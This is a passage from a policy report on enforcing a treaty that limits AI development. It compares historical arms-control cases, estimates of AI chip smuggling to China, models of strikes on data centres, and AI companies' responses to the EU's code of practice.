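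The board's own procedure was much slower. Under its statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but it put off the report in September and November 2025 and again in March 2026, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) recounts. Members wanted to give Iran time to choose a different path, according to a UK government statement (2026). This is close to what Iklé predicted, since the board put the hope of a diplomatic solution ahead of acting on a proven violation. It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding. Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any new sanctions.

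Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the old UN sanctions on Iran returned at the end of September because the mechanism bypassed the veto. But Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, refused to recognise the sanctions. Snapback could restore a legal duty to enforce them, but it could not make those two countries comply.

### What inspectors can still see in Iran

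Before the bombing, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but nobody outside Iran knows how much of the uranium survived. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

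The IAEA knows even less about a fourth plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of November 2026 in which the agency admits that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

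Inspectors' access has shrunk since the first attacks. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November 2025 that inspectors were back at many of the sites that had escaped the bombing. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, predicted that inspections would resume under it, but they did not. By mid-November 2026, the only place inspectors had visited recently was the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Grossi said that month that the agency had been unable to track the enriched uranium for about 18 months.

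Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow, but that it cannot discuss them while the American president is threatening to attack. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister suggested the agency's request to see damaged plants was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. In a joint statement published by the UK government, the four Western governments behind the September resolution reply that nothing technical keeps inspectors out and that no state may suspend its safeguards. They have the better legal case. Iran may be using the threat of attack as an excuse, but the threat is real, and it makes this an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off.

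Estimates differ on how long the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment plants delayed its nuclear program. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated up to two years. The strikes destroyed much of Iran's known enrichment equipment. Inspectors would normally help settle such a disagreement, but after the strikes they no longer had a precise measurement of Iran's uranium, which they had previously known to a tenth of a kilogram.

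### Syria's incomplete disarmament

Syria quickly gave up most of its chemical weapons because of a military threat. On 21 August 2013, during the civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, or more than 1,400 by the American count. The United States prepared to strike Bashar al-Assad's government. Russia, Assad's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and by mid-October Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans them.

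Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships from several countries had removed the last of them by June 2014, and crews destroyed the most dangerous part aboard an American vessel at sea. Nobody had attempted such an operation during a war. Assad had strong reasons to cooperate, since the demand was limited, his most important ally supported it, and the weapons were worth less to him than avoiding American air strikes.

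Syria's declaration was false. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the ban, kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it many times without closing them. From 2014 Syrian forces dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that any member may own, but the convention forbids its use as a weapon. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN held the Syrian government responsible. Syria had therefore either kept some sarin or the means to make it, or started making it again.

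Enforcement was much weaker this time. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation in 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017. In 2018, after an attack on Douma killed 43 people, the United States, Britain and France struck three more sites. The OPCW's members created a new team to identify who carried out attacks, but did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks.

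Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited the inspectors back. In 2025 the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have had a role in the programme, compared with the 27 production facilities that Assad's government had declared. Its teams visited several undeclared sites and collected samples and thousands of documents. As in Iraq, fuller access came only after the government that had hidden the weapons lost power.

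A government can avoid an attack by surrendering most of a forbidden stock while keeping enough to remain dangerous. If a member of an AI regime, under threat, handed over 95% of its undeclared chips, the other members would struggle to justify bombing it over the remaining 5%, even if they suspected that those chips existed.

### The banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol required every country to stop producing it by 2010. The amount in the air was falling as expected until about 2012, when the decline slowed sharply. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues attributed the slowdown to a rise in global emissions, which were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above the 2002–2012 average. Old foam and refrigerators could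 not explain the rise, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

The global figures could not show where the emissions came from, but stations in South Korea and Japan recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind blew from the Chinese mainland. Researchers used weather models to trace the air back to its source. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated that emissions from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40–60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because much of the world has no station close enough. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found 18 Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas because it was cheap and worked well.

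China's government began inspecting foam factories in 2018, closed some illegal producers and tightened its controls on a raw material for the gas. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in one year, to roughly 52,000 tonnes in 2019, close to the 2008–2012 average. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the drop, though that share is quite uncertain. The timing strongly suggests that publicity and enforcement caused the drop, since emissions had stayed high for about five years before anyone reported them.

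No other country had to impose sanctions on China. The violators were mostly small companies disobeying their own government, and legal substitutes for CFC-11 cost only a little more. China's leaders had much to lose in reputation and almost nothing to gain by protecting the foam makers.

### Speed, cost and what remained

| | Iran | Syria | CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a substantial response | 13 years from exposure to the 2015 deal | Ten months from the first big sarin attack to removal of the declared stock | About a year from the first report to a sharp fall |
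| Main enforcers | United States, European powers and the Security Council, then Israel and the United States by force | United States by threat, with Russia's help, and the OPCW | China's own government |
| Main cost | Years of lost trade, then two wars | A large operation at sea, and later missile strikes | Factory inspections and more expensive foam |
| Capability afterwards | Known plants badly damaged, uranium unaccounted for | Most of the stock gone, some ability to attack kept | Emissions back to earlier levels, though anyone with the equipment could start again |

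Who broke the rules explains more of this pattern than how severe the punishment was. China enforced the ban on CFC-11 against its own firms, whereas the governments of Iran and Syria were running the programmes they were supposed to end. If a company hides a training run from its own government, the result may resemble the Chinese case, and publicity may be enough to stop it. An AI project ordered by a government is more likely to resemble the Iranian case, and the government would have more to gain from it than Iran did.

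Three cases are too few for any statistical conclusion, and they are not independent. Iranian leaders had seen what happened to Iraq, and to Libya, whose ruler fell to a Western-backed uprising eight years after he gave up his weapons programme. A government deciding whether to disarm under pressure must judge whether the pressure will stop once it complies. The United States made that harder to believe when it left the 2015 deal and reimposed sanctions while Iran was still complying.

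### Sanctions and sabotage against an AI project

The MIRI draft allows for a similar escalation, from diplomacy to sanctions to destroying AI hardware. Scher and colleagues say its verification is designed to find secret violations and cannot stop open ones. For open violations, the draft relies on export controls and enforcement, and they find it hard to predict how well this would work. They also foresee a version of Iklé's problem, in which leaders who suspect a covert project might consider ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

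Slow enforcement is an obvious weakness. Sanctions took about six years to hurt Iran badly, and the IAEA's board took fifteen months just to send its report. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given AI capability by two-thirds each year. If research continued at that pace, a violator would need only about a quarter as much compute after a fifteen-month delay. The draft restricts research partly for this reason, but a government that was hiding chips could also hide researchers.

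Copying snapback would reduce the delay. Members could agree that chip sales to an accused state would stop after 30 days unless the other members voted to continue them, so neither a hesitant majority nor an ally's veto could block the penalty. These sanctions would hurt a country that imports its chips more than they would hurt the United States or China, which can each make some of what they need and could retaliate against the economies of the countries punishing them.

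Force is faster, but it may not gain much time. A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long attacks on computing hardware would delay a country's progress towards superintelligence. It forecasts US and Chinese compute, assumes that extra compute also speeds up algorithmic progress, and then removes part of the hardware at a chosen date. Across its scenarios, the delay is roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence never gains more than three years, even if the attacker keeps destroying most of the new hardware.

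Destroying existing data centres achieves little in the model because new chips soon replace the destroyed ones. Suppose a country expects its compute to grow 2.5-fold every year, and an attacker destroys 90% of it today. If factories keep delivering on schedule, after one year the country will have 64% of the compute it had planned, and after two years 86%. Attacks on chip production delay progress for longer, but they work best early, when governments have the least evidence that the danger is real.

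In the model, a government under attack can also seize 90% of the surviving compute and give it to the leading AI company. If that company held 25% of the national total before the attack, and the attack destroyed 60% of that total, the company would end up with 36% of the original total. In some of the milder scenarios, the attack therefore strengthens the project it was meant to slow down. To succeed, an attack would also have to hit dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country.

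These results depend on the victim continuing to build at its original pace despite the bombing. Private investors would probably hesitate to fund new data centres in those conditions, though a frightened government might pay instead. The model also describes two countries racing without a treaty. If a treaty had capped chip production, as the MIRI draft allows, a country could not replace its losses so quickly, and an attack would gain more time. But attackers would first have to find the hardware, and inspectors would know least about the site of a covert project.

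### Could the threat be credible?

Supporters of the MIRI draft answer that past enforcement was half-hearted because the stakes were lower. They argue that a government that believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would do almost anything to stop it, even attack a rival's data centres at the risk of war. Other governments would recognise this and submit to inspection, so the coalition would rarely have to carry out its threats.

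The argument depends on how dangerous the enforcer thinks the project is, and on how much of that danger an attack would remove. Suppose a government counts human extinction as a loss of 100 units and a nuclear war as a loss of 50. It thinks an attack would remove a quarter of the danger from a rival's AI project but would have a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, for an expected loss of 5 units. If it puts the chance of extinction from the project at 40%, the attack averts an expected loss of 10 units and is worth the risk. If it puts that chance at 10%, the attack averts only 2.5 units, and the government will hold back. The finding that attacks delay a project by only a few years matters here, because a delay reduces the danger only if people use it to make AI safer or to negotiate.

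The rival must also believe that the enforcer's fear is real. A government that has chosen to build forbidden AI presumably thinks the danger is exaggerated. It may assume that the enforcer privately agrees and that the enforcer's threats are a bluff to protect its own lead.

Critics of such threats argue that nuclear-armed states cannot be coerced in this way, and the record gives them some support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons. Nobody has attacked North Korea's nuclear facilities since its first nuclear test in 2006. But nuclear weapons do not prevent all coercion. In 1962 the United States got the Soviet Union to withdraw its missiles from Cuba through a naval blockade and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. In June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used drones to destroy Russian bombers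 that can carry them, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. These cases suggest that a limited threat against a nuclear power can sometimes work, though the Cuban crisis brought both sides close to war, and the demand that succeeded there was narrower than giving up a technology.

If neither the United States nor China dared to attack the other, each could still respond to a violation by resuming its own AI development. Iklé considered this kind of restoration too weak to deter anyone. It would be a stronger deterrent if both governments expected a renewed race to end in disaster, because the violator would then lose safety that it valued. But a government that expected to win the race would not see its resumption as a punishment.

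## Smuggled AI chips: the record of covert procurement

The trade in smuggled chips is the best available evidence on how hard it might be to find a covert AI project. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese buyers have continued to get them. Like the Khan network, the sellers use intermediaries and lie about who the final user is. But this trade is large and recent enough that researchers have estimated how much of it went undetected.

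### Four years of changing controls

The controls come from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The 2022 rules restricted chips based on how fast they calculated and how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted models but exchanged data more slowly, and so needed no licence. Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year, according to the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. In October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange test with one for performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing power for its size. It also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop China from buying through third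 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but was good at running trained models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers got 1.5 million of them before April 2025, when the US government began to require a licence. The US government relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China. Its conditions include independent testing in the United States and proof that the buyer has adequate security procedures. Evasion is difficult to compare from year to year because these changes could alter whether the same shipment counted as smuggling from one month to the next.

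The latest change concerns chips that never enter China. BIS (2026) announced it in a press release on 15 November 2026, saying that companies must not get round the existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The full text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the sender knows will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to a Chinese company. The same applies if the data centre will supply a company that has a Chinese parent or is from Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Services that recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

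The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the American rules' measure of computing power. This is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the figure to TechCrunch. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations and a month to perform 10^24, the level above which the MIRI draft would ban training.

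A data centre that takes on a Chinese customer after its chips arrive must then get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from that date to get a licence. Because that period runs until mid-February 2027, it is too early to judge how well the rule works.

The text also confirms the licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts American companies only if they meet reporting requirements. BIS threatens to impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion and to lower their status in the American export system.

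### Epoch AI's two estimates

The fullest estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The paper combines two estimates, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching users in China. Both cover only chips that physically entered China.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, most of them unproven. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips. Many of these were B200s, a newer Nvidia model with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the total comes to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000), account for almost nine-tenths of that total.

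Epoch AI then adjusts for the quality of the evidence. Its model assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, as did between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It also subtracts about a fifth to account for inaccurate reports. A rough calculation using the middle of each range gives 106,000 H100-equivalents for Supermicro, 56,000 for Megaspeed and 30,000 for the smaller cases. Subtracting a fifth from the total leaves about 150,000.

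The next step is to divide the 150,000 by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected, which nobody has measured. If they detected 10%, the true total is 1.5 million. At 25% it is 600,000, and at 80% it is about 190,000. Epoch AI uses 25% as its central value, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion, while the rate for corporate fraud is about 33%. Epoch AI gives the plausible range as 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. With the 60% limit, the lowest total in this rough calculation would be 250,000.

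Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. The assumption is reasonable, but the chips in those earlier shipments have already arrived by the time they are detected. The full simulation gives a median estimate of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

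The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, and that most of them sell between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows larger volumes for the months when Washington restricted the H20, because the Financial Times reported that one seller sold almost $400 million worth of chips then. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers a reporter could find.

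These ranges are so wide that plausible values give very different totals. Sixty sellers with 1,500 chips each would move 90,000 in a year, while 150 sellers with 6,000 each would move 900,000. The median estimate for resale is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining the two, Epoch AI estimates a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The chips that have publicly been alleged to be smuggled equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which puts the legal stock at roughly 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate gives a total of 1.86 million, so smuggled chips would be about a third of the compute inside China, or more than half at the top of the interval.

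The combined interval is narrower than either estimate's own interval because Epoch AI averaged random draws from both, and high draws from one were often offset by low draws from the other. The narrower interval makes sense if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. But both rely heavily on press investigations, and both may count some of the same chips, since sellers in the Financial Times report stocked Supermicro machines. The real uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests.

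Epoch AI also considers it almost certain that the true total exceeds 300,000. That seems too confident, because the public allegations add up to only about 170,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing.

### How other estimates compare

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate for 2024 alone. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000 smuggled chips and a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

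ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025.

| | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | Total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 216,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The chip counts are fairly close, and much of the difference in the last column comes from converting them. Epoch AI thinks roughly half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or the even newer B300s, whereas ChinaTalk assumes a larger share were H100s.

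The three estimates agree partly because they share methods and evidence. ChinaTalk reused the CNAS result, and Epoch AI based the resale part of its estimate on CNAS's work. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, although the amount of smuggling had not changed. Another large indictment could raise all three estimates.

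### The Supermicro prosecution

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers, the machines that hold AI chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw is a co-founder who sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor. Prosecutors allege that the men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy servers that then went to China without the necessary licences.

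Prosecutors say this company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. They specifically trace at least $510 million of servers to China, over a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors also claim most of the servers the company ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so its model counts at least half of the $2.5 billion as having gone there.

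Only Sun has admitted guilt. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or whether the other two men took part.

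Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to a little-known website (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior management had not known of the alleged scheme (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

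Prosecutors say that a Commerce Department officer came to check some of the servers, supposedly in storage, after they had already gone to China, and that Sun helped to deceive the officer. If so, the visit failed much as the official emissions tests of Volkswagen's cars did, because the people under inspection controlled what the inspector saw. The charges also came late, more than two years after the scheme allegedly began around October 2023, though officials had suspended some shipments before the charges.

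### The Megaspeed allegations

The case against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is much less certain. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation that found Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. Epoch AI based the large Megaspeed figure in its list on the difference of 50,000 chips.

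Like a shortfall in an IAEA inspector's count of nuclear material, this gap is a reason to investigate but cannot show where the missing items went. Some of the chips might be in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not counted.

The US government has investigated Megaspeed since 2024, and MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises the official account. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Justice Department later took charge of what is now a criminal investigation, and had announced no charges by late November 2026.

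On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Sending American technology to a listed company requires a licence, which the department will normally refuse. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or might do so. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not claim any diversion had occurred.

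Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it obeys American export controls. Another of the companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would challenge the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* reports that Singapore is examining whether Megaspeed broke local laws.

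The listing came seventeen months after officials visited the company. Nvidia's own refusal to sell will have reduced the harm from that delay, but unlike a government listing, it did not bind other suppliers. The department acted after two weeks of public criticism, which began when a scandal linked Nvidia's chief executive to a former Megaspeed executive. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that American officials suspect the former executive of spying for China, which calls the accusation groundless. The attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion. If the suspicion is right, it would suggest that the Chinese state was interested in the company, but it would not show that any chips reached China.

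### Renting, subsidiaries and copied answers

Chinese developers have also obtained American computing power in lawful or arguably lawful ways. ChinaTalk's breakdown of the compute available to China suggests these routes mattered more than smuggling.

| Source | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
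| Compute reached remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 |

Remote access is the least certain of the four, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It includes data centres that Chinese companies built abroad and capacity they rent there. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that until November 2026, American rules restricted chip shipments but generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries. The Biden administration had tried to close this route in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

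Distance is unlikely to stop Chinese companies from training large models on chips abroad, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. ChinaTalk doubts that such training is possible because data takes time to travel, but US senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips abroad.

How the American rules apply to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries is disputed. Since November 2023, the rules have required a licence to sell advanced chips to these subsidiaries, including those in countries such as Malaysia. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the Commerce Department opened a gap in this requirement in May 2025 when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License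 Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* affirmed that subsidiaries still needed a licence. A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this had been the rule since 2023.

Nobody has published a count of the chips that subsidiaries received in the intervening year. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had received without a valid licence. A company that bought chips in that year may have knowingly broken the rule or relied on what officials appeared to be saying. Treaty members would have the same trouble telling evasion from confusion if the treaty's administrators left a rule unenforced for a year.

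A developer can also reduce the compute it needs through distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training its own model to imitate the answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of the same practice. American developers' terms of use generally forbid distillation, but it does not break the chip controls, and its status under other laws is unsettled.

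Distillation makes training compute an even rougher measure of capability, because a model trained with 10^24 operations on answers from a rival's stronger model may be more capable than one trained from scratch with the same amount. The rival may notice the questions sent to its model, however, and could report copying that a count of operations would miss.

### How far the comparison holds

The smuggling estimates describe evasion under weak enforcement. CNAS reports that just three smuggling cases made about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. CNAS thinks each of the documented 2024 cases could have brought a penalty of more than $200 million.

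Under the earlier cheating condition, with an average profit of $47 million and a penalty of $200 million, smuggling is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 47/247, or 19%. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, so a smuggler who always paid the penalty when caught would probably not find it worthwhile. But CNAS finds that smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to penalties. If only half of those caught paid, the threshold would rise to 32%, and smuggling would be worthwhile again. The comparison is loose, because Epoch AI's figure is the share of chips detected rather than the risk to each smuggler. Still, it suggests that more reliable punishment might reduce smuggling even if detection did not improve.

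A treaty could make punishment more reliable because both the US and China would police the trade. The current controls are American, and selling restricted chips is not a crime in China, so sellers there can advertise online and talk to reporters. If China had agreed to the limits, it could close the marketplaces and prosecute buyers as well as sellers, much as it acted against the foam makers who used CFC-11. But AI chips are far more valuable than CFC-11, so their buyers would resist harder.

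Countries on the smuggling routes would also have more reason to help if they belonged to the treaty. Singapore has already charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers, and Malaysia said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports. The current record therefore probably makes procurement look easier than it would be for a company hiding a project from its own government.

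The record of smuggling looks less reassuring when the cheater is a government. A government could protect the smugglers, pay them whatever they asked and keep the trade out of public marketplaces. It might not need smugglers if it could take chips from its own factories. Much of what researchers know about the current trade comes from sellers seeking customers, and a state project would leave no comparable evidence in the market. Epoch AI's 25% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of catching a state project.

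The higher price of smuggled chips would also hardly deter a government that expects a decisive lead. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one case it lists involved about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. At those rates, a covert buyer would pay an extra $125–250 million for that many chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks.

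Slow detection would also help such a government. A prosecutor can still punish a smuggler two years after the chips arrive, and the conviction may deter others, but a treaty's overseers have to act within the breakout time. Chips that entered China secretly before a treaty began would be even harder to find, because they would be missing from the overseers' records from the start.

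## How AI developers have treated existing rules and pledges

Most of the companies a shared regime would oversee buy their chips legally and publish a good deal about their work. Their record under current laws and pledges is an imperfect guide to how they would treat stricter rules, because a company that ignores a voluntary pledge might still obey a law with heavy penalties.

### Europe's code of practice

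The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to help companies fulfil those duties, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is for the few with the most advanced models.

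Signing the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. The first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty (Kroet, 2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports.

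Meta had still not signed a year later, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the AI Act, which binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The code is only a convenient way to prove compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that has not signed must prove compliance by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect smaller fines. A signatory may withdraw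 at any time, but it must then prove compliance without the code, which is harder.

An AI treaty could borrow this design, which requires companies to comply but lets them choose how to show it. However, signing only made a legal duty easier to meet, so the long list of signatories is weak evidence of who would accept a more demanding rule.

The list has also changed without explanation. An older copy on the European Commission's website has 28 names, not counting xAI, and a later one has 21. Eight names are gone, none of them a leading developer, and one is new. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed organisations that do not make general-purpose models. Under a treaty on dangerous AI, it would matter which had happened, so the overseers should announce each departure with its date and reason.

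### Other ways to stay outside

Several companies have kept products out of Europe, at least for a time. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that could handle both images and text from the EU, because it found European regulation too unpredictable. It released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 under a licence that barred companies based in the EU from using them. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025 and blamed competition law. Google held back its chatbot Bard until July 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information.

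These disputes were mostly about privacy and competition, so they are weak evidence of how companies respond to safety rules. But they show that a large developer will give up some European sales, at least for a while, to avoid a rule it dislikes. Meta still trained its models and offered them elsewhere. A treaty that limited training would have to apply where the computers are, since a model can be dangerous to people in countries where its developer has never offered it.

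Some developers fall outside a rule because their revenue or training compute is below its threshold. California's law imposes its heavier duties only on covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue can therefore train a very large model without those duties. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most capable open models of early 2025, but its training used less than half of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can still put a model below that threshold in the same category as those above it if it judges the model equally capable. Neither example shows a company deliberately staying below a threshold. Revenue is still the wrong measure for a treaty to use, because a secret project may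 have none.

Outsiders may not be far behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. If the leading developers all stopped for six months to improve their safeguards, outsiders that kept their pace would catch up after about four months and be ahead for the last two.

That calculation may be too pessimistic. Outsiders learn from the leaders' published methods and train their own models on answers from the leaders' models, so they would probably slow down if the leaders stopped. The four-month figure also compares only released models, and a developer's best internal model may be months ahead of anything it sells. However, the figure is an average, and open models have sometimes almost closed the gap.

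### Anthropic's pause pledge and clauses about rivals

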